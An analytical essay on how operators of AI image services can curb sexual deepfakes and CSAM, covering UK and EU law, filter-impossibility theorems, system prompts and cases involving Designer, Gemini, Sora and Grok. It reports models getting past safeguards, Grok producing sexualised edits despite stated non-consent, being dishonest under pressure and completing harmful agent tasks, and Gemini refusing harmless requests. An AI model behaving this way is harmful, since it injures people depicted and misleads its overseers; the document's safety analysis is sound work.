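*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that prominent AI companies' terms of service, and the way the companies enforce them, also discourage outside researchers from many kinds of good-faith testing. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they test its model or publish the results. A company can solve this by promising to do neither, but it can't waive the criminal law on CSAM.

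Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. While its bill was before Parliament, a UK government policy paper described the same problem as Pfefferkorn: developers could not tell when safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked, and they needed to test continuously. The original clause covered only tests to investigate generators of child abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed a broader clause. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) described it as also covering non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

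The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, does not give testers a general exemption. According to the UK government's factsheet on CSAM, the Act's technology testing defence lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess image generators built for child abuse material, for purposes such as finding out what they can do. Under the clause in the policy paper, ministers create the defences by regulation, for people the Secretary of State has authorised. A company that tests without authorisation can't rely on the defence, even if its intentions are good.

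This gives the state control over who handles illegal material, which Pfefferkorn's proposal would have to secure another way. It also suits planned testing better than emergencies, because an operator that changes a filter on Monday and wants to know by Wednesday whether the change worked must already have authorisation.

### What European law demands

Legislators have also had to choose a standard of reliability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM to the practices prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The regulation requires companies that offer general image services to take reasonable measures, but does not require them to prevent every prohibited picture.

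The regulation bans a company from offering a system in two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photos. The second, which is the relevant one for services such as Grok and ChatGPT, is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or functions, and users can obtain it without significant technical modification. For the second ban to apply, the system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

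The regulation does not require safeguards to block all prohibited material, although "reliably prevent" sounds close to the strictest standard. Its preamble treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material in each specific case. A court could still read "reliably" more strictly than the preamble does, because a preamble guides the interpretation of the articles but cannot override them.

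In effect, legislators limited the miss rate without giving a number. The regulation doesn't specify whether letting through one in a thousand prohibited requests is acceptable, or how often an outcome must recur to count as reproducible. Because safeguards are compared with the state of the art, the acceptable rate will probably fall as other companies' safeguards improve. A filter that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028, even if its miss rate stays the same.

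The preamble's examples of safeguards include instructions, filters on requests and outputs, and usage restrictions, which an operator can change quickly. They also include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse, which take longer. The regulation doesn't require any particular safeguard, so an operator may rely on settings alone if they are good enough. But "demonstrably" means the operator needs evidence, and the rule of three gives an idea of how much.

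The law also takes account of persistent users. During the negotiations, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse their systems or break through the protections. The final text partly reflects this position. A company with adequate safeguards does not breach the ban because one user gets past them, but safeguards are adequate only if they account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. When somebody reports a successful attempt, the company must make reasonable corrections. A single fix and a single test will therefore not keep an operator compliant for long.

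The ban's provision on intimate imagery is narrower than much of the public debate was. It applies to realistic pictures that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal the intimate parts. Many of the bikini edits that made Grok notorious would therefore fall outside this part of the ban if they showed adults, although SpaceXSI's own policy and other laws may still forbid them. Pictures of children fall under a separate definition in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse.

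The European Union's ban on CSAM does not apply where national law recognises a defence for people who handle such material legitimately, and the preamble gives red teaming to check compliance as an example. Because the defence depends on national law, a company with engineers in several member states may need to check the law in each state.

British law again relies on reasonableness. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. Defendants have a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The word "all" makes this standard demanding, but it is still a test of effort rather than of whether a prohibited picture ever appeared. The offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the defendant made or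 supplied the tool to generate such images, which is easier to show for an undressing app than for a general image service.

A company that breaks the EU ban faces fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission's guidelines on how the bans apply are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

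## Whether open-ended outputs defeat a small fix

The European rule is based on the assumption that an operator can make its safeguards good enough. According to one general argument against quick fixes, no operator could do this through settings alone. An image generator can make an unlimited variety of pictures, and many different requests lead to prohibited ones. A settings change covers only the requests its author foresaw and the pictures its detector recognises. Reliable prevention has to cover the rest as well, so by this argument a settings change can't be reliable.

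If this argument is right, operators needn't wait for test results, because no filter or instruction could pass the tests. The argument is strong for lists of forbidden words but much weaker for a check on the finished picture. It fails when the operator removes a whole function that the prohibited pictures depend on.

### Why variety alone is not the obstacle

Requests do vary enormously. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible twenty-word requests is a 1 followed by 80 zeros. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too many for anyone to read. No single word appears in all the requests that lead to nudity, because the generator fills in whatever the user leaves out.

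An unlimited set can still be easy to sort. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but the last digit always shows whether a number is odd or even. A short rule can therefore cover cases its author never thought of, provided they share something the rule can check. Nude pictures all show a naked body, while the requests for them share very little, so an operator can do better by checking the pictures than by checking the requests.

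How much a fix must cover also depends on how reliable it has to be. If an operator promises that the service will never produce a prohibited picture, the fix must cover every request that could produce one. An operator that promises only a low miss rate can leave some of those requests uncovered, as long as users hardly ever send them.

### Microsoft's change to Designer

In January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X and other sites. The news site 404 Media traced them to Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Microsoft's terms already prohibited nudity and pornography, as VentureBeat pointed out, but the company's checks had not enforced that ban.

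Microsoft changed Designer within days. The changes included stronger filtering of the request text, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* reports that requests known to get past the earlier keyword block no longer worked. Microsoft told VentureBeat, in a statement reproduced by TipRanks, that it had strengthened its existing safety systems. It had been unable to confirm that the pictures on X came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*.

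Those changes were not enough. A Microsoft employee later produced more evidence that Designer's guardrails didn't work, and Neowin reports that the company blocked some more request wordings a few days after he repeated his concerns. We would expect this sequence from the argument from open-endedness, because blocking the wordings engineers know about has no effect on the ones they haven't seen.

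The episode is weaker evidence of how much the change achieved. Without miss rates from before and after, we can't tell how much safer Designer became, and the employee's evidence may have concerned other kinds of picture. The change also caused little disruption, because people who wanted a birthday card or a logo could carry on as before.

At the same time, X took the blunter step of blocking searches for "Taylor Swift", according to B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*. The block also affected fans looking for concert news. A search block doesn't change what a generator can make, but it shows what a list of words does well. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which forbid a listed pattern such as a particular slur, from semantic rules, which forbid a meaning such as instructions for a crime.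 Software can enforce a syntactic rule exactly, as X did with one phrase, because it only has to look for the pattern. Microsoft wanted to stop a kind of picture, and no list of phrases corresponds to that.

### Checking the picture instead of the request

Turning on an output filter is also a settings change, but it doesn't require anyone to predict the requests, because the filter checks the image instead. If ten thousand differently worded requests all lead to a photo of a naked man, the filter only has to recognize that kind of photo. The check is the same whether the user asked for nudity openly, hinted at it, or asked for a day at the beach and got it by accident.

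A trained classifier can also recognise pictures unlike any its engineers collected, including pictures that didn't exist when they trained it.

The classifier will have blind spots. One trained mostly on photographs, for example, may do badly on paintings or cartoons. Engineers can measure whether a particular classifier is wrong too often, and the answer may differ between classifiers. This objection is different from the original claim that no settings change could possibly cover unforeseen requests.

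An operator would face the difficulty with consent even if the generator could make only a hundred different pictures, so it does not come from the variety of outputs.

### What theorists have proved about filters

Several groups of computer scientists have tried to prove limits on what filtering can do. Their theorems concern filters placed around large language models, and only some also apply to pictures.

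*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, starts with computer programs because language models can write them. It uses Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. If the answer to a question about a program's behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. An operator that wants to ban harmful programs therefore can't build a filter that judges every program correctly. The proof assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, although predicting a program's behaviour is hard in practice too.

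Rice's theorem doesn't apply to finished pictures. A picture of a given size has a fixed number of pixels, and each pixel can take a limited number of colours, so the number of possible pictures is finite. Once people had agreed on a rule, a table could in principle list whether each picture is prohibited. The table would be too large for any computer to store, but Rice's theorem is about problems that no algorithm can solve, even with unlimited memory.

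The theorem is more relevant to request filters, because a request filter has to predict what the generator will draw. Glukhov and colleagues argue that when a request contains instructions that work like a program, running the model is the only way to find out what the request will produce. An image service can do this routinely, because a diffusion model stops after a set number of steps and the operator can examine the result before the user sees it.

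A further theorem by Glukhov and colleagues applies to texts of limited length. It treats a text as forbidden if the recipient can turn it back into a forbidden text, and it assumes the model can make any reversible change the user specifies. If the operator doesn't know which changes a user can reverse, any output might be a disguised version of a forbidden one. The only consistent policies are then to allow everything or to allow nothing.

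Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models didn't always meet that assumption, but they expected greater power and added tools to bring the models closer. Image generators are generally further from it because they produce an approximation of what the user describes rather than an exact transformation. The definition also fits pictures less well. Instructions for a crime are dangerous because of the information in them, whatever form it takes, whereas operators mostly define a prohibited picture by what a viewer sees.

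Glukhov and colleagues also show that a filter that judges each output separately can't rule out harm that arises only when a user combines several harmless outputs. This matters less for a rule about single pictures, because a prohibited picture made by the service itself is one output, which the filter can examine.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about filters that screen a model's requests. It mainly assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects, and that there are time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. Under these assumptions, for at least one language model, there is a supply of requests that make it produce harmful output and that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

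The theorem doesn't show that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that anyone who offers a filter as a general solution, without seeing inside the model, needs it to work for all models. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), defends the assumption about speed by noting that companies usually filter with much smaller models than the ones they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive.

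Many image services have the same imbalance, since a small classifier often checks requests before a large language model processes them. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a request filter alone. It matters less for a service that passes the user's text straight to a simple encoder, which can't carry out long calculations. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that rewrite requests instead of rejecting them, using an extra assumption about hidden marks in text that survive rewriting.

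Their theorem on output filters applies only where harm is difficult to judge, though it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain clients. The damage appears long after anyone has read the plan. They note that an output filter is "trivial" to construct when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

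How far the theorem applies to image generation depends largely on that remark. People can see at a glance whether most pictures show a naked body, so the theorem does not rule out a filter for plain nudity. Building a good one is still harder than "trivial" suggests, because classifiers make mistakes and people disagree about borderline pictures.

All these results describe the worst case. They prove that failures exist, but not how many there are or how often users would come across them. Every theorem would still be true if a service let through only one prohibited request in a million. Glukhov and colleagues concede that users may not be able to find the unverifiable cases reliably, and that insisting on a guarantee may be too cautious. The theorems are therefore strong evidence against a promise that a filtered service will never produce a prohibited output, but hardly any evidence against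 a promise of a low miss rate.

They don't show that retraining would do better, either. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) proves a related limit for the language model itself. As Glukhov and colleagues summarise it, this limit holds whenever an unwanted output has any chance of appearing.

Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to get a guarantee. The operator approves a fixed set of outputs in advance and lets the model return nothing else. They acknowledge that this makes the model much less useful, since it works like a large lookup table. An image service built this way would be a stock-photo library. Applying the same idea to functions is more practical, because the operator can remove one function completely and leave most of the service open-ended.

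### Switching off a function

When an operator switches off photo editing, the service no longer accepts or changes photos. It can't carry out a request to edit one, however the request is worded. The change therefore blocks even editing requests that nobody foresaw, without a detector having to recognise them.

Disabling the function is certain to work only if the operator does so on its own servers, on every access route, and for every user. Hiding a button may leave the function within reach, and X's paywall of January 2026 did not disable it for everyone.

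For removing a function to work, the prohibited kind of picture must also depend on that function. Without uploads, a stranger can't use the service to undress someone in a holiday photo, but the generator can still draw an invented woman naked.

### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google made a much broader cut in February 2024, when it halted its Gemini chatbot's image tool. Gemini had been able to create pictures of people for about three weeks when users noticed that it showed historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, including racially diverse Nazis, and seemed to refuse requests for white men. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

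The fault came partly from a measure similar in kind to a settings change. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, Gemini was rewriting users' requests to make the people in its pictures more diverse. That made sense when a request left ethnicity open. Writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that the tuning "failed to account for cases" that should clearly not show a range of people. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google had applied a rule to requests it hadn't considered and blocked others it had no reason to block, and both mistakes are easy to make with an open-ended system.

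On 21 February Google said it was working to improve Gemini's pictures "immediately", and the next day it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, as Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024) reports. Users could still generate images of animals and other subjects, according to Android Central's *Google halts AI image generation on Gemini following backlash* (2024).

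The following Monday, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a "couple of weeks, few weeks", Gizmodo (2024) reported. It took about six months, until August, when Google announced in *New in Gemini* that users would again be able to generate pictures of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Google first offered an early version to paying users, in English. It said it had made technical improvements, expanded its tests and carried out red teaming. It still did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively sexual scenes, and it conceded that not every picture would be perfect.

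The pause shows that an operator can stop a very large class of pictures within a day. However, a ban on people is harder to enforce cleanly than a ban on editing, because it removes a subject but leaves image generation running. If someone asks for a busy street without mentioning people, the service has to detect that the picture will contain them. Raghavan's post doesn't explain how Google handled such requests, and some permitted pictures may well have included a few pedestrians in the background.

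Such mistakes matter less under a broad rule than under a narrow one. If an operator blocks all pictures of people in order to stop sexual ones, a sexual picture gets through only when the service doesn't detect a person who takes up most of the frame. Detecting a person in the foreground is much easier than telling a sexual pose from an athletic one, so even a mediocre detector can stop nearly everything the operator cares about.

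To do this, Google gave up nearly every use of the feature that involved people. For six months, most Gemini users couldn't generate even the ordinary pictures Raghavan had given as examples, football players and someone walking a dog, because both include people.

### OpenAI's pause on Martin Luther King Jr.

OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction in October 2025, a few weeks after it launched Sora 2, its app for making realistic videos. Users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful, including some that showed him using racist language. His daughter, Bernice A. King, complained that his image was being used in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Gutierrez, 2025). On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced that the company was pausing depictions of him, according to UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). OpenAI also said it was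 strengthening its guardrails for historical figures.

The block covered only King, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that OpenAI acted only after his estate asked. Other dead celebrities, such as Robin Williams, had also appeared in controversial Sora videos. Estates and authorised representatives could ask OpenAI not to use a person's likeness, according to CP24 (2025), but each request adds only one name to the list. Families have little reason to ask before someone abuses a relative's likeness, so a list built this way tends to lag behind the harm.

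In its statement on the pause, OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that families should ultimately have control. A ban on King's likeness stops the racist fakes, but it also stops a teacher from generating a video of him at the March on Washington for a class. The rule was quick to write because OpenAI didn't have to decide which videos were respectful.

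The company still had to recognise King, which is easy when a request names him. If a request only describes him, the service has to recognise his face or voice in the finished video. There seems to be no public test of how well the block held, so this case is better evidence that an operator can act quickly than that such a block is complete. The block also couldn't affect videos that users had already saved and shared. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes a fake video of King swearing that somebody posted directly beneath OpenAI's statement.

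### What more certainty costs

The table sets the three cases beside a complete stop to photo editing.

| Change | What the operator blocks | Permitted pictures lost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, January 2024 | Known wordings that led to explicit pictures of celebrities | Few | Prohibited pictures from wordings the engineers don't know |
| Sora, October 2025 | One man's likeness | Respectful, educational and satirical videos of him | Fakes of everyone else; any video of him that the service fails to recognise |
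| Gemini, February to August 2024 | All pictures of people | Nearly everything with a human being in it | Pictures in which the service overlooks a person |
| Photo editing switched off | All edits of uploaded photos | Shop catalogues, restored family photos and every other honest edit | Prohibited pictures made from text alone |

The most reliable changes worked because the operator blocked a whole group of pictures instead of trying to separate the permitted ones from the prohibited ones within it. Blocking a larger group requires less knowledge of where the prohibited category ends, but it also blocks more permitted pictures.

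Suppose, using invented figures, that a service receives a million requests a day, of which 300,000 would produce pictures of people, and that 1,000 of those pictures are prohibited. An output filter that misses 2 percent of prohibited pictures and wrongly blocks 1 percent of permitted pictures of people would let through 20 prohibited pictures and block about 3,000 permitted ones. A ban on all pictures of people, if it worked perfectly, would let through no prohibited pictures and block 299,000 permitted ones. The ban would therefore stop 20 more prohibited pictures than the filter but block about 296,000 more permitted ones, or about 14,800 for each extra prohibited picture stopped.

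Whether that is acceptable depends on the category of picture. Many people would accept it to prevent 20 pictures of child abuse, but few would accept it to prevent 20 nudes of adults who don't exist. An operator can also adjust its filter's threshold to reach a compromise, but no threshold prevents prohibited pictures as reliably as not offering the function at all.

The operator can limit the disruption to legitimate uses by disabling only the smallest function that the prohibited category needs. The Grok affair centred on strangers' photos, so xAI could have switched off the editing of uploaded and posted photos and still let people generate footballers from text. Shops and families would have lost an editing tool, but other users would have been unaffected. Nudity can't be isolated this way, because the generator draws naked bodies with the same function it uses for everything else.

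Operators also tend to switch a function off only until they can repair it. Google and OpenAI both called their measures a pause. A pause can be very reliable while it lasts, and it gives engineers time to build and test a fix that takes longer. Once the function returns, the service must again separate permitted pictures from prohibited ones, and the operator must again measure how often it fails.

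## Written instructions to the model

The fastest way for an operator to change what its service refuses is to rewrite the system prompt, which an engineer can do in minutes without retraining any network. After xAI rewrote Grok's instructions in July 2025, Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a non-profit that explains what AI systems can do, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. How much a new prompt changes the pictures depends on whether a request reaches the language model and what the language model does with it.

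### What the instructions change

The service joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one text, and the model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next token. Developers train the model to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages. Adding an instruction to refuse swimwear requests therefore makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 always blocks anything that scores 0.9, but a model told to refuse will sometimes comply, particularly if the request looks unlike anything the instruction describes.

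If the model refuses a request, the generator never starts. The model can also accept the request but change it before passing it to the generator. For example, an operator could instruct the model to specify ordinary clothes for everyone in a picture unless the user asks for something else. A request for a woman reading on a beach would then reach the generator as a woman in a summer dress reading on a beach, which leaves the generator less to fill in. Google had Gemini rewrite requests in this way to make the people in its pictures more diverse, and the results led to the 2024 pause.

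Neither effect changes the image generator's weights, so it can still draw everything it could before. If the language model wrongly accepts one request in a hundred, the generator will draw that picture, and only an output filter can then block it.

Operators also can't easily predict from an instruction's wording how strongly it will affect the model. In July 2025 Grok began to repeat antisemitic tropes. According to the programmer Simon Willison, xAI blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Few people would have expected that line to have such a strong effect, so operators have to test a new instruction as carefully as a new filter. Willison also noticed that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that the published prompt is the one in use. Willison thought xAI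 should publish new prompts automatically, because updating the public copy by hand was clearly not working.

### Where the instructions have no effect

Some requests never pass through the language model that received the new instructions. A service may have an editing button that sends the photo and a short command straight to the generator. A developer may buy access to the generator alone and build a product with no chat model in it. In both cases, the instructions have no effect on the pictures, however strict they are.

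Other requests pass through a language model with different instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes two versions, one for the consumer website and one for businesses that use the developer interface. Only users of the developer interface could supply their own system prompt, so xAI tested whether a hostile one would defeat the model's safeguards. xAI reports that the model answered about 1 percent of the harmful requests in that test.

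A new system prompt for the @Grok account alone would not have changed Grok elsewhere, just as X's January paywall did not cover the standalone Grok app. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate pictures in the app without a subscription. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, tested the app, the website and the @Grok account separately. It found that Grok produced harmful material, including sexually violent language, even with "Kids Mode" switched on.

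### xAI's instructions to Grok

xAI says it publishes the system prompts of its consumer products, so Grok makes a better example than most services. The GitHub user pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy of Grok 4's instructions that dates from December 2025 at the latest. It is not an official copy, but it contains the direction to "assume good intent" that Belanger reported from xAI's own guidelines in January.

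The text begins by giving the safety rules priority over any other instruction the model may receive. It then forbids Grok to help with requests that show clear intent to carry out any of the listed activities. The list starts with creating or distributing CSAM, "including any fictional depictions", followed by other sexual exploitation of children, violent crime, hacking and weapons.

The instructions also include several directions that narrow this ban. xAI tells Grok to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent and not to assume the worst without evidence. For example, xAI says that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean someone is underage. Grok should also treat users as adults, avoid lecturing them, and enforce no further content policies. xAI places no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults.

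The list does not include intimate pictures of real adults. xAI's acceptable use policy at the time did forbid pornographic likenesses of people, but that policy was addressed to users, and these instructions told the model not to add rules of its own. A model that followed them perfectly would have had little reason to refuse to put an adult stranger in a bikini. The instructions also required Grok to ask for confirmation before generating a new image if someone seemed to want one, but allowed it to edit an image whenever the user instructed it to.

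xAI could have closed this gap with one added sentence, which is the best argument for starting with the system prompt. An operator whose instructions omit a prohibited category should certainly add it, because it costs almost nothing and some requests will then meet a refusal that they did not meet before. It doesn't follow that the sentence would have stopped most of the pictures.

xAI kept the clear-intent standard through the scandal. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, states the aim as refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" without refusing too many sensitive or controversial ones. At the end of December, when users were already asking Grok to undress people, xAI (2025) updated its framework for managing severe risks and again built its "basic refusal policy" on clear intent. An unofficial archive by elifuzz, in *grok*, has a system prompt from February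 2026 that tells the model not to help people who are "clearly trying" to commit crimes. The standard was still there when xAI (2026) revised the framework in June.

These documents mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, so they may omit rules that xAI applies only to pictures. Grok also had safeguards besides its instructions. The Grok 4 card lists a filter that rejects requests for CSAM, and by November xAI had a new input filter that it called more robust.

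### Why intent is a poor test

xAI acknowledges in the Grok 4 card that it is often difficult to distinguish bad intent from "mere curiosity" because a model sees so little context. Requests to change an outfit are a clear example, since a shop and a harasser can use the same words.

When requests contain this little evidence of the user's purpose, the presumption in the instructions decides most cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 1,000 requests to change the clothes of someone in a photo, and that 200 come from people who want to humiliate the person shown. If only 10 of those 200 reveal their purpose, a model that applies the clear-intent rule perfectly refuses those 10 and accepts the other 190, for a miss rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of zero. A more capable model would miss the same 190, because the text of those requests doesn't reveal their purpose.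 The operator could reverse the presumption and refuse every such edit unless the user gives evidence of consent, which would stop nearly all of the 200 but also most of the 800 permitted requests.

xAI seems to have applied a standard designed for answering questions, the presumption of good faith, to a tool that makes pictures. The presumption makes more sense for written answers. If a novelist asks how a poison works, a general answer does little harm by itself, and a chatbot that treats every such question as evidence of a planned murder is useless. The danger depends mostly on what the reader does with the answer, so the reader's intent matters. A sexualised picture of a real person can harm that person as soon as somebody else sees it, even if the user meant it as a joke. For CSAM, the user's purpose matters even less, because the operator wants no such picture to exist.

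The direction about the words "teenage" and "girl" has the same weakness. People do use "girl" for grown women, and a model discussing a film can leave the age open, but a generator has to draw a person who looks some particular age. An instruction to assume the best lets the request proceed and leaves that age to the generator. The operator could instead tell the model to refuse anything sexual whenever the age is in doubt, and to state in all its other orders to the generator that adults should look clearly adult. Both changes of wording should help, though the model would still have to notice that a request was sexual and the generator would still have to follow the order.

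An image model may produce a prohibited picture even when the user says that the person shown has not consented. Android Headlines describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and asked Grok to alter them, sometimes saying that the person shown had not consented or was particularly vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January 2026, Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 cases. The reporters couldn't see the system prompt in use at the time, so we can't tell whether Grok failed to follow a rule about consent or had no such rule.

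### Prohibited pictures from innocent requests

Instructions about intent also rely on prohibited pictures coming from prohibited requests. Georges's point about training pictures shows why they may not. If the generator has learned to associate an ordinary setting with revealing dress, the language model can correctly find nothing wrong with a request and the service can still produce a picture that its operator prohibits.

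Jess Weatherbed described her test of xAI's video tool, Grok Imagine, on 5 August in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). The tool makes a still picture from a text request, then turns it into a short video in one of four styles, which The Independent lists as "custom", "normal", "fun" and "spicy". Weatherbed asked for Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella music festival and chose "spicy" for the video, which showed Swift nude.

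This case only partly fits the accident Georges described. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) explains that xAI built the "spicy" setting to add provocative elements, so some of the nudity probably came from the setting rather than the training pictures. Weatherbed's test is also one journalist's experience and gives no failure rate. Still, a rule that refuses requests with clear intent to make nude pictures of real people would have allowed this request, because the sexual element came after the user had finished typing.

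The test also suggests a quick change that would probably have worked better than a new instruction to the chat model. xAI could have removed its own "spicy" style setting, or disabled it for any picture that shows a recognisable person, without changing the generator. The other three styles might still have produced some nudity by accident, but the service would no longer have added it on purpose.

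### Georges's easy tweaks

To address both problems, Georges advised xAI to rewrite Grok's guidance, because the existing text gave users the benefit of the doubt. Georges also recommended checking each request before making a picture and then checking the finished picture, so that a bad result from an innocent request can still be blocked. xAI should not rely on the generator to enforce its own rules, Georges added.

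The last part of the advice follows from his point about training data. If a generator has learned to connect swimming with revealing poses, such a picture fits what it learned, and nothing in the network marks it as a mistake. A separately trained classifier also makes errors, but they are less likely to coincide with the generator's. In a service with a separate language model, that model can check the words with some independence. It can't check the picture unless the operator sends the picture back to it, which in effect creates an output filter. Self-checking is weaker still in a service where one network handles both the conversation and the images, because the same associations may influence both how it draws a picture and how it assesses the result.

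Georges has a commercial interest in such checks, which is a reason for caution about the word "easy". But his reasoning doesn't depend on whose classifier xAI would use, and OpenAI runs its own checks at the same points. A more important limitation is that he had no inside knowledge and could not know which of the recommended checks xAI already had. The two model cards of 2025 suggest that it had at least some filtering of requests. If so, his most useful advice was probably to check finished pictures, or to repair a request filter that was letting too much through.

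The easy tweaks Georges proposed to make Grok safer were mostly filtering, rather than rewriting a few sentences of its instructions. Filtering is still a settings change, but it needs a classifier, a threshold and tests of both. His proposal is not evidence that new wording would be enough, and his warning about innocent requests is a reason to think it wouldn't be.

### How much a new system prompt achieves

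No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to show how much changing the system prompt alone affects what an image service refuses. The closest figures come from tests of text models.

For the Grok 4 card, xAI wrote requests for help with serious crimes and translated them into several languages, producing thousands of requests. Another model then judged whether Grok refused. With the safeguards in place, the share of requests Grok answered rounded to zero, and it was at most about 1 percent when testers tried to defeat the safeguards. xAI writes that including the refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" harmful answers, and that Grok visibly reasoned about the policy before refusing. But the card doesn't give the rate without the policy, so an outsider can't work out how much the instructions contributed.

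These results are weak evidence about pictures, partly because the answers were text. xAI also wrote every request to show clear intent, which is what its policy requires the model to look for. The test therefore measured how well Grok applied the rule to the requests the rule was written for, and left out ambiguous requests, which probably make up most of the traffic to a photo editor.

Two other results on the card are worse. On AgentHarm, a public test in which a model has to carry out harmful tasks in several steps with software tools, Grok complied with 14 percent of the requests even without any attempt to trick it. This test may be closer to an image service, where the language model also acts by calling a tool, although the tasks are different. xAI also used the system prompt to tell Grok not to deceive people, and reports that this sharply reduced deception, but Grok was still dishonest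 on 43 percent of the questions in a test that puts models under pressure to lie. An instruction can evidently change a model's behaviour greatly and still leave a failure rate that no operator would accept for a prohibited category.

The best recent figures on pictures concern training. OpenAI sent ChatGPT Images 2.0 3,112 requests designed to produce many kinds of prohibited pictures. In the ordinary "instant" mode, 22.0 percent of the pictures broke the company's rules before its filters were taken into account. In thinking mode, where a reasoning model prepares the picture, the share was 6.7 percent over 6,944 attempts. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. The two modes differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the model in front of the generator can prevent many prohibited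 pictures, though not all.

xAI has moved in the same direction. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trains the model on worked examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, and then rewards it for handling both harmful and harmless requests correctly. This takes longer than editing a system prompt, but it changes only the language model. It can make Grok apply the clear-intent rule more consistently, though it can't supply the facts about age and consent that the request leaves out.

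An operator could measure the effect of its instructions by sending the same requests to the service under the old and new system prompts and counting the prohibited pictures produced under each. It would use the same generator both times and set the filters to record their results without blocking anything. Repeating the test with permitted requests would show how many the service wrongly refuses under the new prompt. For any category that is legal to test, this would take a few days' work at most and provide a measurement that outsiders cannot make.

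## Filters on requests and on finished images

When the language model wrongly accepts a request, a filter can still block the request or the resulting picture. Operators check requests with word lists and text classifiers, and check uploads and finished pictures with image classifiers.

### Checking the request

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any request containing a forbidden word. An engineer can add a word in minutes and knows exactly which requests the change will affect. But a ban on "nude" also blocks requests for nude-coloured shoes, and a ban on "breast" blocks requests for leaflets about cancer screening. A word list also misses requests that lead to the same picture without using the word, which was the weakness of Microsoft's first repairs to Designer.

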